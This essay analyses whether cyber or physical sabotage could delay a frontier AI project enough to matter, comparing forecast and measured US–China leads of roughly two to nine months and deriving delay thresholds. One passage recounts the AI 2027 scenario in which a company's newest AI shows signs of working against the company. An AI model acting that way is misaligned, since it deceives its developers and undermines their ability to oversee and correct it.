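# Can sabotage delay an AI project long enough to matter when its lead is a few months?

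## Why compare sabotage delays with the leader's head start?

Several companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build AI that matches people at intellectual work. Some want to go further and build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a powerful state would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival reach superintelligence alone. Sabotage here means any cyber or physical attack that delays a project.

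Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and an attack delays it by three weeks. The leader still finishes first, but its lead shrinks from 26 weeks to 23. Whether that matters depends on what the leader could have done with the lost three weeks and what the rival can do with the time it gains.

Sabotage delays need to be compared with the leader's head start because estimates of the two overlap. Almost no attack could erase a ten-year lead, though one might erase a lead of ten days. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025), put China about six months behind the United States, while Dean, in *Security Forecast* (2025), expects that a successful covert attack could disrupt a project for weeks or months.

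The leader is the project that is ahead in a race, and the follower is its nearest rival. The lead (L) is how much later the follower reaches a given level of capability than the leader does. The sabotage delay (D) is how much later a project reaches a given level because of an attack, after making up any lost time it can. Both are measured in calendar time. A project that stands idle for a month but later makes up a week has a D of about three weeks.

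### What a frontier project consists of

A frontier project tries to train an AI system more capable than any that exists. It needs specialised chips to do the computations for training, and data centres to house, power and cool them. It also needs researchers and engineers, their code, and recent discoveries about how to train a model well, which Dean calls algorithmic secrets. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers that make up the AI.

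The parts differ greatly in size and in how many people have access to them. Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company could work with the weights as part of their daily research in late 2024, and he projects that a frontier model's weights will grow to about ten terabytes by April 2027. The most useful secrets of a given month might fit into ten kilobytes of plain text, so a researcher could memorize much of them. The parts also differ in how a project would replace them. A project that keeps a second copy of its weights still has its model after losing the first, but it would have to rebuild a destroyed data centre.

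### The race in AI 2027

A race scenario is a forecast, often told as a story, in which rival projects rush towards superintelligence because each fears what the other would do with it. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published the detailed scenario *AI 2027*, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Its main foreign rival, DeepCent, stands in for China's leading AI company and is about six months behind in mid-2026, when the Chinese state starts to pool the country's AI research around it. OpenBrain has computing power equal to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in late 2025, while all of China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power the following year. Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model in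 February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote two endings and meant the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI that matches humans in general, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### How a lead of months could grow

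Forecasters take a two-month lead seriously in AI, though it would matter little in most industries. Their reason is automated AI research, in which AI systems choose experiments, write the code, run the tests and decide what to try next. *AI 2027* measures the effect with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a project does a week and a half of research in one week. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 by early 2026, 10 in June 2027, 25 in August and about 50 in September.

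Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. If this loop is strong enough once AI does the research itself, the result is rapid, self-reinforcing progress called an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the term "intelligence recursion", which refers to fully autonomous AI research.

*AI 2027* distinguishes a superhuman coder, which does the programming part of AI research better than the best human, from a superhuman AI researcher, which does all of the intellectual work better. It estimates that humans working on the software without AI help would need a median of about three and a half years to get from the first to the second. It then assumes that AI speeds up this work by a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25 along the way, which shortens the time to about four months. In the scenario's "race" ending, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the superhuman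 researcher in August, an AI researcher vastly better than any human in November, and superintelligence in December.

On that calendar, a follower two months behind would be at the leader's October level when the leader reaches superintelligence in December. That is one milestone behind where the leader was in November. In early 2026, the same two-month lead would have meant only a somewhat different coding assistant.

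In two months, a leader with a multiplier of 25 does about 50 months of research at the human pace, or a little over four years' worth. This overstates its overall progress, because the multiplier covers only algorithms. The paper attributes about half of recent AI progress to growing computing power, which AI researchers do not speed up in the same way. By its estimate, a multiplier of 10 means overall progress at about five times the normal speed. Halving the four years in the same way leaves roughly two years of progress, which is still a large gap.

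Acceleration also increases the amount of research lost to an attack. When algorithmic research runs at 25 times the human pace, a three-week delay loses 75 weeks of research at the human pace. A six-month lead represents more research too, and is still about nine times as long as the delay, so a fast takeoff does not by itself make sabotage trivial or important.

The compression also can't last indefinitely. *AI 2027* considers a multiplier of 100 in a field where human researchers would have run into physical limits after five to ten years. The AIs would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days and then slow down. A follower could then catch up fairly soon after the leader stalls, and the lead would matter only for what the leader had done with it in the meantime. *AI 2027* estimates that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than it describes.

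### Who attacks whom

Either the leader or the follower can delay the other. If the leader is 26 weeks ahead and an attack causes a three-week delay, the follower's attack shrinks the lead to 23 weeks, and the leader's attack extends it to 29. If each delays the other by three weeks, the lead stays at 26 weeks and both finish later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly distinguishes racing, which has slowing down the adversary as a central aim, from mutual deterrence, which slows both sides.

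In the scenario, the leading side attacks after the theft of February 2027, when the American president authorises cyber attacks on DeepCent. By then DeepCent has moved much of its computing power into a heavily protected zone, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, expects the attackers to do better as their AI improves. He forecasts that in December 2027 American sabotage will slow DeepCent's research by 40%, while Chinese sabotage will slow OpenBrain's by 5%. The difference comes mostly from how good each side's AI is at hacking, so in this forecast being ahead also makes a project better at sabotage.

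One reason for a leader to sabotage a rival it is already beating is that a longer lead gives it more time to be cautious. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest AI is working against the company and asks to shelve it until they understand more. The executives are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and they fear that a pause would hand over the lead. Three more weeks of lead would have given OpenBrain three more weeks to pause and investigate, if it chose to use them that way.

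Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is mainly concerned with the follower's attack. It proposes that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear strike because the other would strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that under MAIM the rival instead acts before the dangerous AI exists, without waiting for an attack. The rival could use covert sabotage, open cyber attacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes. MAIM therefore assumes that rivals have time to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group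 concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes a remark in which Hendrycks expected an intelligence recursion to take months and rivals to be able to notice and disrupt it.

A follower's third option is theft. Stealing weights does not delay the leader, but it can move the follower forward. In the scenario, stolen weights and secrets help DeepCent go from six months behind to two, a far bigger change than the three weeks in the opening example. Theft can therefore shorten the lead that a sabotage delay has to be compared with.

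### What three weeks might be worth

One answer is that a three-week delay is too small to matter. Wildeford and Delaney point out that cyber attacks may not stop a project, and that its owners can rebuild destroyed data centres or move training to other sites. They also doubt that a lead of months is worth as much as racers suppose. They say the United States kept a lead from 2022 to 2025 while AI improved at a manageable pace, and no sudden jump turned that lead into dominance. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further, denying that the race has a clear finish line. It notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years, and predicts that competitors will replicate advanced AI too. If there is no finish line, shortening a lead by three weeks makes very little difference. A leading scenario also allows for its pace to be wrong by a factor of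 five, so three weeks is well within the uncertainty of the forecast.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same short leads. If being a few months ahead is enough to secure a decisive strategic advantage, a few weeks is a large part of the winning margin. Such an advantage is a position so strong that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, can mount serious resistance. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability once development accelerates. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same case and quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." In *AI 2027*, American defence officials consider whether a six-month lead might leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberspace.

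How much a delay matters depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the last stretch of development before artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a trade-off. If the takeoff is too fast, China may not see it coming, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get a decisive advantage. If it takes months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A delay would add to that time, and would be worth most to a follower that had noticed late.

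A third answer is that the threat of sabotage matters more than the delay it causes. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM can be useful even if it never stops a determined rival. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which leaves less for research, and it has a reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. It may also find a negotiated limit more attractive. On this view, a government could get most of what it wants from sabotage without carrying any out, and measuring D in weeks misses this larger effect.

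But a threat to attack has little force if the attack would achieve little. MIRI discusses a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky that the signatories of an AI treaty be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. According to MIRI, one of the proposal's key assumptions is that a successful attack forestalls smarter-than-human AI. An attack that sets a project back three weeks only postpones such AI by three weeks. A government deciding whether to take the threat seriously would want to know how many times its rival could repeat the attack and how long a delay each one would cause.

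## How large a lead do forecasters assume, and how large is it now?

*AI 2027* and Wildeford and Delaney's article both assume that China lags by six months, which is typical of forecasts from 2025. Dean also assumes a six-month lag, until early 2027. These three estimates aren't independent, since two come from the same team. But several groups have since measured the gap, and most find that the best Chinese models of 2026 match American models from four to eight months earlier.

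### The leads in the scenarios

Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare their assumed six-month lead with a real case. In December 2024 OpenAI released its o1 model, and a month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good. Kokotajlo's group thinks the true gap was wider than the one month between releases, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months and had something as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out. Dean also measures his six-month lead from the models American companies have internally.

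*AI 2027* also describes a race among American companies. In July 2027, the trailing American companies release AIs nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. That puts them about six months behind, in the middle of the three-to-nine-month range the scenario gives for late 2025. By August, China is closer to OpenBrain than they are because it has stolen OpenBrain's weights.

| Forecast | Follower and date | Assumed lead |
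|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Other companies, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | China, mid-2026 | About 6 months |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Other American companies, July 2027 | About 6 months |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | China after the theft, August and September 2027 | 2 months |
| Dean (April 2025) | China, until early 2027 | About 6 months |
| Wildeford and Delaney (2025) | China, 2025 | About 6 months |

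In July 2026 the group behind the scenario published a plan for avoiding such a race. Axios' *First look* reported that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified deal between the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and openly. Thomas Larsen told Axios that development might then take about a decade instead of a year. A two-month lead would matter much less in that case, because it would be a sixtieth of the development time instead of a sixth.

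### What testers have measured

Testers mostly compare released models. They run each model on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and find when the best American model was about as good as a given Chinese model. The Chinese model's lag is the time from that date to its own release. Leading Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while leading American companies keep theirs closed, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a fair guide to how far China is behind.

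The longest record comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a separate analysis of January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. Its average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so by this measure the gap has grown slightly.

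The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) used a different combined index and matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which came out only 3.4 months earlier.

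Other tests cover hacking alone. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The newest figure is from October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

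| Tester | Chinese or open-weight models | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
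| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The follower in all of these comparisons is Chinese or open-weight, but the leader's nearest rival may well be another American company. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in the spring of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the three-point gap between these models equals two to three months of progress, which is less than the margins of error. If a foreign state delayed only OpenAI by three months, another American company might take the lead. For sabotage between states, the gap between the foreign project and the best American one therefore matters more.

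### Why the measurements differ

Even for GLM-5.2 alone, estimates of the lag range from 3.4 months to almost seven, partly because a model can be close behind in one skill and far behind in another. When AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the longer test less weight because it has few tests of that kind and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

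AI research is the skill that would matter most in an intelligence explosion, but neither AISI nor CAISI tested it directly in these evaluations. The closest skill they tested was software engineering. On CAISI's private benchmark, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The gap was much smaller on the mathematics contests, but both models scored above 95% there, which left little room for a difference to show.

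The measured gap also depends on who chooses the benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind American models, while CAISI found that it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may work harder at raising their scores on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

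Private tests could exaggerate the gap too. A tester who wants to keep the questions secret may run a Chinese model through an outside hosting company, which might run it badly. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's eight-month estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark as a check. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the race, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months.

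CAISI's calculation borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a one-half probability of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has roughly twelve times the odds of solving any one task. To turn scores into months, CAISI plots them against release dates and draws one trend line for each country. The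 lag is the distance between the two lines along the time axis.

Epoch AI matches models differently, and its estimate of a four-month lag is the low end of what its data support because its rule favors the follower. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model could count as level even if it was probably weaker. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which at 14 points a year comes to almost seven months.

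Some of the disagreement arises because the best score jumps when a company releases a new model, rather than rising steadily. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if counted from GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the scores, as CAISI does. If the best score had risen steadily from GPT-5's at 14 points a year, it would have reached 151.6 in September 2025, seven months before Kimi K2.6 came out.

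### Models that companies keep to themselves

A race depends on what each project can use internally, and the leader may not release its best model for months. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March 2027 and releases a smaller, weaker version in July. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that a delay of a few months between internal results and release is common. Epoch AI says its figures may be too low because leading American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

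The follower can hold models back too, so the correction depends on the difference:

internal lead = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If Chinese models are seven months behind American ones in public, the internal lead depends on how long companies wait before releasing a model. It is nine months if American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, and seven months if both wait three.

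The size of this correction could change quickly. Dean expects Chinese companies to share their work fairly freely while they are well behind, because they gain from each other's ideas and have little that would help the Americans. He expects them to become secretive once they get close, which would make public benchmarks less informative about the race just as it became tighter.

### How far away is the leader's current level?

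A seven-month lag means that China reached a past American level seven months after the US did. Reaching the current American level may take more or less time. When yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2 to a model from 3.4 months earlier, both scored about 51 on the index, but the best closed model already scored 60. It was unknown how long an open-weight model would take to reach 60.

Hacking shows the same problem. GLM-5.2 matched American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated attack, compared with 11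 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes didn't estimate Kimi K3's lag in months, but its results are consistent with a follower that is improving fast and is still far behind.

The lead L, the extra time the follower needs to reach a given level, can therefore be longer than the lag that testers report. Suppose the follower is where the leader was two months ago and works at half the leader's pace. It will need four months to cover what the leader covered in two, so L at the leader's current level is four months. If neither changes pace, in four months the follower will be four months behind by the testers' method and will need another eight to reach the level the leader has by then. For a follower that works faster than the leader, L is shorter than the reported lag.

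*AI 2027* has DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027 and moving at half OpenBrain's pace. DeepCent's AIs make research ten times faster, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain's.

### Theft shortens the lead and computing power lengthens it

In the scenario, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, which cuts the lead almost immediately. China's spies have been collecting algorithmic secrets for years, but its leaders think they can steal a model's weights perhaps once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They have to choose between taking an early model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal. They wait for Agent-2, which OpenBrain only began to refine in January, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours.

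The theft briefly gives DeepCent nearly the same model as OpenBrain. But DeepCent needs a month or so to get the model running efficiently on its own chips, and OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March. By August DeepCent is two months behind again, because the theft gives it a model that OpenBrain soon surpasses but does much less to speed up its later progress.

The pace depends mainly on computing power, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. In their April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave China 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, equal to 3 million H100s. They expected half of that to be new within the year: the equivalent of 800,000 H100s from Huawei, 450,000 smuggled and 250,000 imported legally. The chips China makes itself are about three years behind, and a mixture of types is harder to use together. By August 2027, the forecast has China's share down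 to 10%, while OpenBrain has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. This gap is why the forecasters expect DeepCent to fall further behind unless it steals again.

In the scenario, the American government plans to widen the gap further if China threatens its lead, by taking data centres from trailing American companies and giving them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain would then have half of the world's AI computing power, five times China's share.

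Comparing computing power makes the American lead look far larger than comparing benchmark scores does. Both comparisons can be right, because a follower can evidently get near an old level with much less computing power than the leader used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, though its figure for GPT-5 is very rough. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. That doesn't mean a follower could have reached that level first. The computing power that a project has for experiments is also a better guide to its future pace than the amount it used to train one model.

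Another theft could shorten the lead again. Dean polled security professionals at workshops and found strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, which he takes as a sign that current protection is far too weak. Security level 5 for model weights is meant to withstand the most capable states. Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort starting from protection against criminal groups would need about 12 months to reach it, which is longer than the lead in most of these estimates.

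Secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are much smaller. Under Dean's security levels for secrets, at most one kilobyte of the most important recent findings may leak in a month, whereas the weights he has in mind are about two terabytes. He expects American protection of secrets to reach level 5 only in 2028, so even a leader whose weights are safe could keep losing part of its lead through leaks of what its employees know.

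### A range to work with

In the race between the United States and China, a reasonable range for the lead is two to nine months (about 9 to 39 weeks), with six months (26 weeks) as the central case. Forecasters usually assume six months, and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI's stricter matching rule both give the same figure. Nine months is the top of the range that Kokotajlo and his colleagues give for rival companies. It is also CAISI's figure of eight months plus one month for models that companies hold back.

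The evidence for a two-month lead is much weaker. It comes from a scenario in which China has stolen the leader's weights, and even then China, at its slower pace, would need more than two months to reach the leader's current level. DeepSeek's own benchmarks also suggested two months, but CAISI's tests did not support them. The lead could also be longer than nine months. Chinese models have trailed by as much as 14 months since 2023, and if the leader kept its best models private for six months while its rival published immediately, a public lag of seven months would mean an internal lead of 13.

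## When is a delay long enough to change the outcome?

A delay shorter than the lead can still change the outcome, because the leader may need part of its lead to turn superintelligence into power over its rivals, or may have planned to spend some months of it making the AI safe. The formulas and worked cases that follow are arithmetic from the definitions of lead and delay, not published forecasts.

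### Thresholds for an attack on the leader

Count time in months from the day the leader would reach superintelligence if nobody attacked it. The follower gets there in month L. An attack moves the leader's arrival to month D and leaves the follower's where it was, so the lead shrinks to L − D. The follower overtakes if

D > L.

In its analysis of MAIM, IAPS counts attacks as successful only if they delay American AI development by at least six months. The central estimate of the lead is also six months, so a delay of exactly that length would bring the two projects level.

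The leader can also finish first and still gain little. The conversion time (W) is how long a leader needs between reaching superintelligence and being able to use it decisively against rivals. Without an attack the leader is ready in month W, and with one it is ready in month D + W. If the follower reaches superintelligence before then, it can presumably resist. The attack therefore denies the leader a decisive strategic advantage if

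D > L − W.

The leader's spare time is L − W. If W is longer than L, the leader would not have gained a decisive advantage even without the attack. So a delay changes this outcome only when the lead is longer than W but shorter than W + D, a range as wide as the delay. Suppose W is three months and every lead from two to nine months is equally likely. A one-month delay then has a one in seven chance of changing the outcome, and a three-month delay has a three in seven chance.

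A similar threshold applies to safety work. If the leader planned to spend S months of its lead on safety, an attack cuts into that time if D > L − S. If it planned to spend its whole lead on safety, any delay cuts into that time. A leader that wants both safety work and a decisive advantage needs a lead of at least S + W, so a delay longer than L − S − W forces it to give up some of the safety work or the decisive advantage.

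When the leader attacks the follower, a delay of D extends the leader's lead from L to L + D. This can give the leader a decisive advantage it would not otherwise have. If the lead is two months and the leader needs three months to convert it into a decisive advantage, the follower catches up a month before the conversion is complete. Delaying the follower by six weeks extends the lead to three and a half months, which is enough.

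### Two worked cases

In the first case, the leader is six months ahead, needs three months to convert, and loses one month to an attack. In the second, it is four months ahead, needs three and a half months, and also loses one month.

| | L = 6, W = 3, D = 1 | L = 4, W = 3.5, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches superintelligence | Month 1 instead of 0 | Month 1 instead of 0 |
| Leader can use it decisively | Month 4 instead of 3 | Month 4.5 instead of 3.5 |
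| Follower reaches superintelligence | Month 6 | Month 4 |
| Result of the attack | Leader keeps its advantage | Leader is ready half a month too late |

In the first case, the attack only cuts the leader's spare time from three months to two. In the second case, the leader had only half a month to spare. It still reaches superintelligence three months before the follower, but that is no longer enough time to use it decisively. With the central lead of six months, a one-month delay would have this effect only if W were between five and six months.

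Real thresholds would be less sharp. IAPS stresses that no single moment marks the arrival of superintelligence, and that a week's lead would not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capability. A follower that has just reached superintelligence might also need time to build defences. If it needs B months, the threshold rises to D > L + B − W. In the second case, a follower that needs a month to prepare would have to delay the leader by more than a month and a half, so the one-month attack would fail.

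### What a faster pace changes

If both projects follow the same capability curve, a month's delay shortens the lead by one month, however fast AI is improving at the time. If the leader's capability at time t is f(t), the follower's is f(t − L), where L is the lead in months. If the leader stops completely for D months and then resumes, its capability becomes f(t − D). The follower then reaches each new level L − D months after the leader, whatever the shape of f. A month lost in 2026 would therefore shorten the final lead as much as a month lost in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

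*AI 2027* roughly fits this assumption in the summer of 2027. In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has the multiplier of 10 that OpenBrain had in June.

A faster pace means each lost month contains more research. Dean lists multipliers for both projects that show how many months of human-pace work each lost month contains.

| Date | Leader's multiplier | Follower's multiplier | Research the leader loses in a month | Research the follower loses in a month |
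|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 25 months | 10 months |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 months (83 years) | 200 months (17 years) |

The December figures sound more dramatic than they are, because human researchers would themselves find progress harder and harder over 83 years.

Because research accelerates, the later months of a lead contain more research than the earlier ones. If OpenBrain's multiplier grew by the same percentage each month from 10 in June to 25 in August, it did about 13 months of human-pace research in the first month and 20 in the second. Stopping it for a month in August would let DeepCent make up the first 13. That would halve the two-month lead, but DeepCent would still have 20 of the original 33 months of research to do. A short delay therefore reduces the gap in capability by a smaller share than the gap in time, so it helps an attacker less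 if capability is what it cares about.

### Slowdowns need time to add up

Continuing sabotage may slow a project without stopping it. If it takes away a share s of the project's research speed for T months, the project does only (1 − s) × T months' worth of work in that time. The delay is

D = s × T.

Dean makes the same conversion when he treats an extra month of lead, gained within three months, as a slowdown of roughly 33%.

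T includes the extra time that the sabotage causes. Suppose a leader would need nine months to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, as in *AI 2027*. With a 10% slowdown, T is ten months and the delay is 10% of that, or one month. The same slowdown causes much less delay in a shorter race.

| Time to superintelligence without sabotage | Delay from a 10% slowdown | Slowdown needed for a three-month delay |
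|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 days | 50% |
| 9 months | 1 month | 25% |
| 13 months | 1.4 months | 19% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 8% |

In the first worked case, the leader has three months to spare, so the follower would need to cause a slowdown of more than 25% over a nine-month race to deny the leader its advantage. That is more than five times the 5% slowdown Dean expects Chinese sabotage to achieve by December 2027.

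Forecasts of the takeoff's length differ widely. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated the time for each step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. They estimated that going from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human would take 19 years of human work. They expected AI to speed up this work by a factor that rises from 25 to 250, and their median dates for the two milestones are four months apart.

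Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for the whole takeoff is about a year. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario's "race" ending. Their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100, or from three months to more than 70 years after the coder arrives. They acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment. They also assume that projects don't increase the computing power they use for training, and an increase would shorten the takeoff. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch together expected the first step, from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, to take 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

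Hendrycks and Khoja report that in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take "months to years" to produce superintelligence. They were answering David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, who argued that it could take days to weeks. At that speed, continuing sabotage would hardly matter, because even halving the speed of a two-week takeoff would delay the leader by only two weeks.

Sceptics expect AI's advance to take decades. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes two bottlenecks behind this view. A shortage of computing power slows AI research, while regulations and the time needed to build factories slow AI's effect on the economy. *AI 2027* rejects the first bottleneck because better researchers can get more out of the same chips. If the sceptics are right, even a slowdown of a few percent could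 add up to months, but a lead of a few months would be worth much less.

Sabotage can also start before the takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the models behind the scenario, predicts that AI will fully automate coding three to five years later than the old forecast did. A later takeoff isn't necessarily slower, but it gives saboteurs more time. A 2% slowdown over four years adds up to a delay of about a month.

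### Chips keep arriving during a stop

A project may recover some of the time it loses when work stops. New chips keep arriving during the stop, and the project can use them when it restarts. *AI 2027* attributes only about half of ordinary progress to better algorithms, so a project whose work on algorithms stops for a month restarts about half a month behind.

This cushion shrinks once AI accelerates research, because AI speeds up work on algorithms far more than deliveries of chips. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times as fast, algorithms account for m / (m + 1) of all progress, and an outage causes a lasting delay equal to that share of its length. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 25 in August 2027, which gives shares of 60% and 96%. A 30-day outage would therefore set the project back by about 18 days at the earlier date and 29 at the later one. The calculation assumes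 that the attack destroys no chips and that the project can put new ones to work immediately. Still, it suggests that an attacker who can only cause short outages would do better to wait.

Automation also makes outages worse because AI researchers run on the same chips as their experiments, whereas human researchers can read, plan and write code while a data centre is down. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run 250,000 copies of its Agent-3 model, which write and test code, and another 25% for experiments. An outage across its data centres would stop both.

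### A follower that copies can't overtake

The thresholds also assume that the follower keeps making progress while the leader makes none. That may be wrong if the follower depends on the leader's discoveries. IAPS suggests that China may count on following quickly, partly by stealing model weights well into the intelligence explosion.

In the extreme case, the follower makes no advances of its own and needs L months to copy each of the leader's. Delaying the leader by D months then delays the follower by D months too, because it has nothing new to copy, so the lead stays at L however long the attack lasts. If copying accounts for half of the follower's progress, the lead might shrink by only about half of D. Sabotage and theft therefore work against each other to some extent, since a state that stops its rival's research has no new secrets to steal.

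In *AI 2027*, this dependence ends in August 2027, when American surveillance catches the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain. DeepCent then has to train its own models, so it would gain more from a delay to OpenBrain, but it has far less computing power for its own work.

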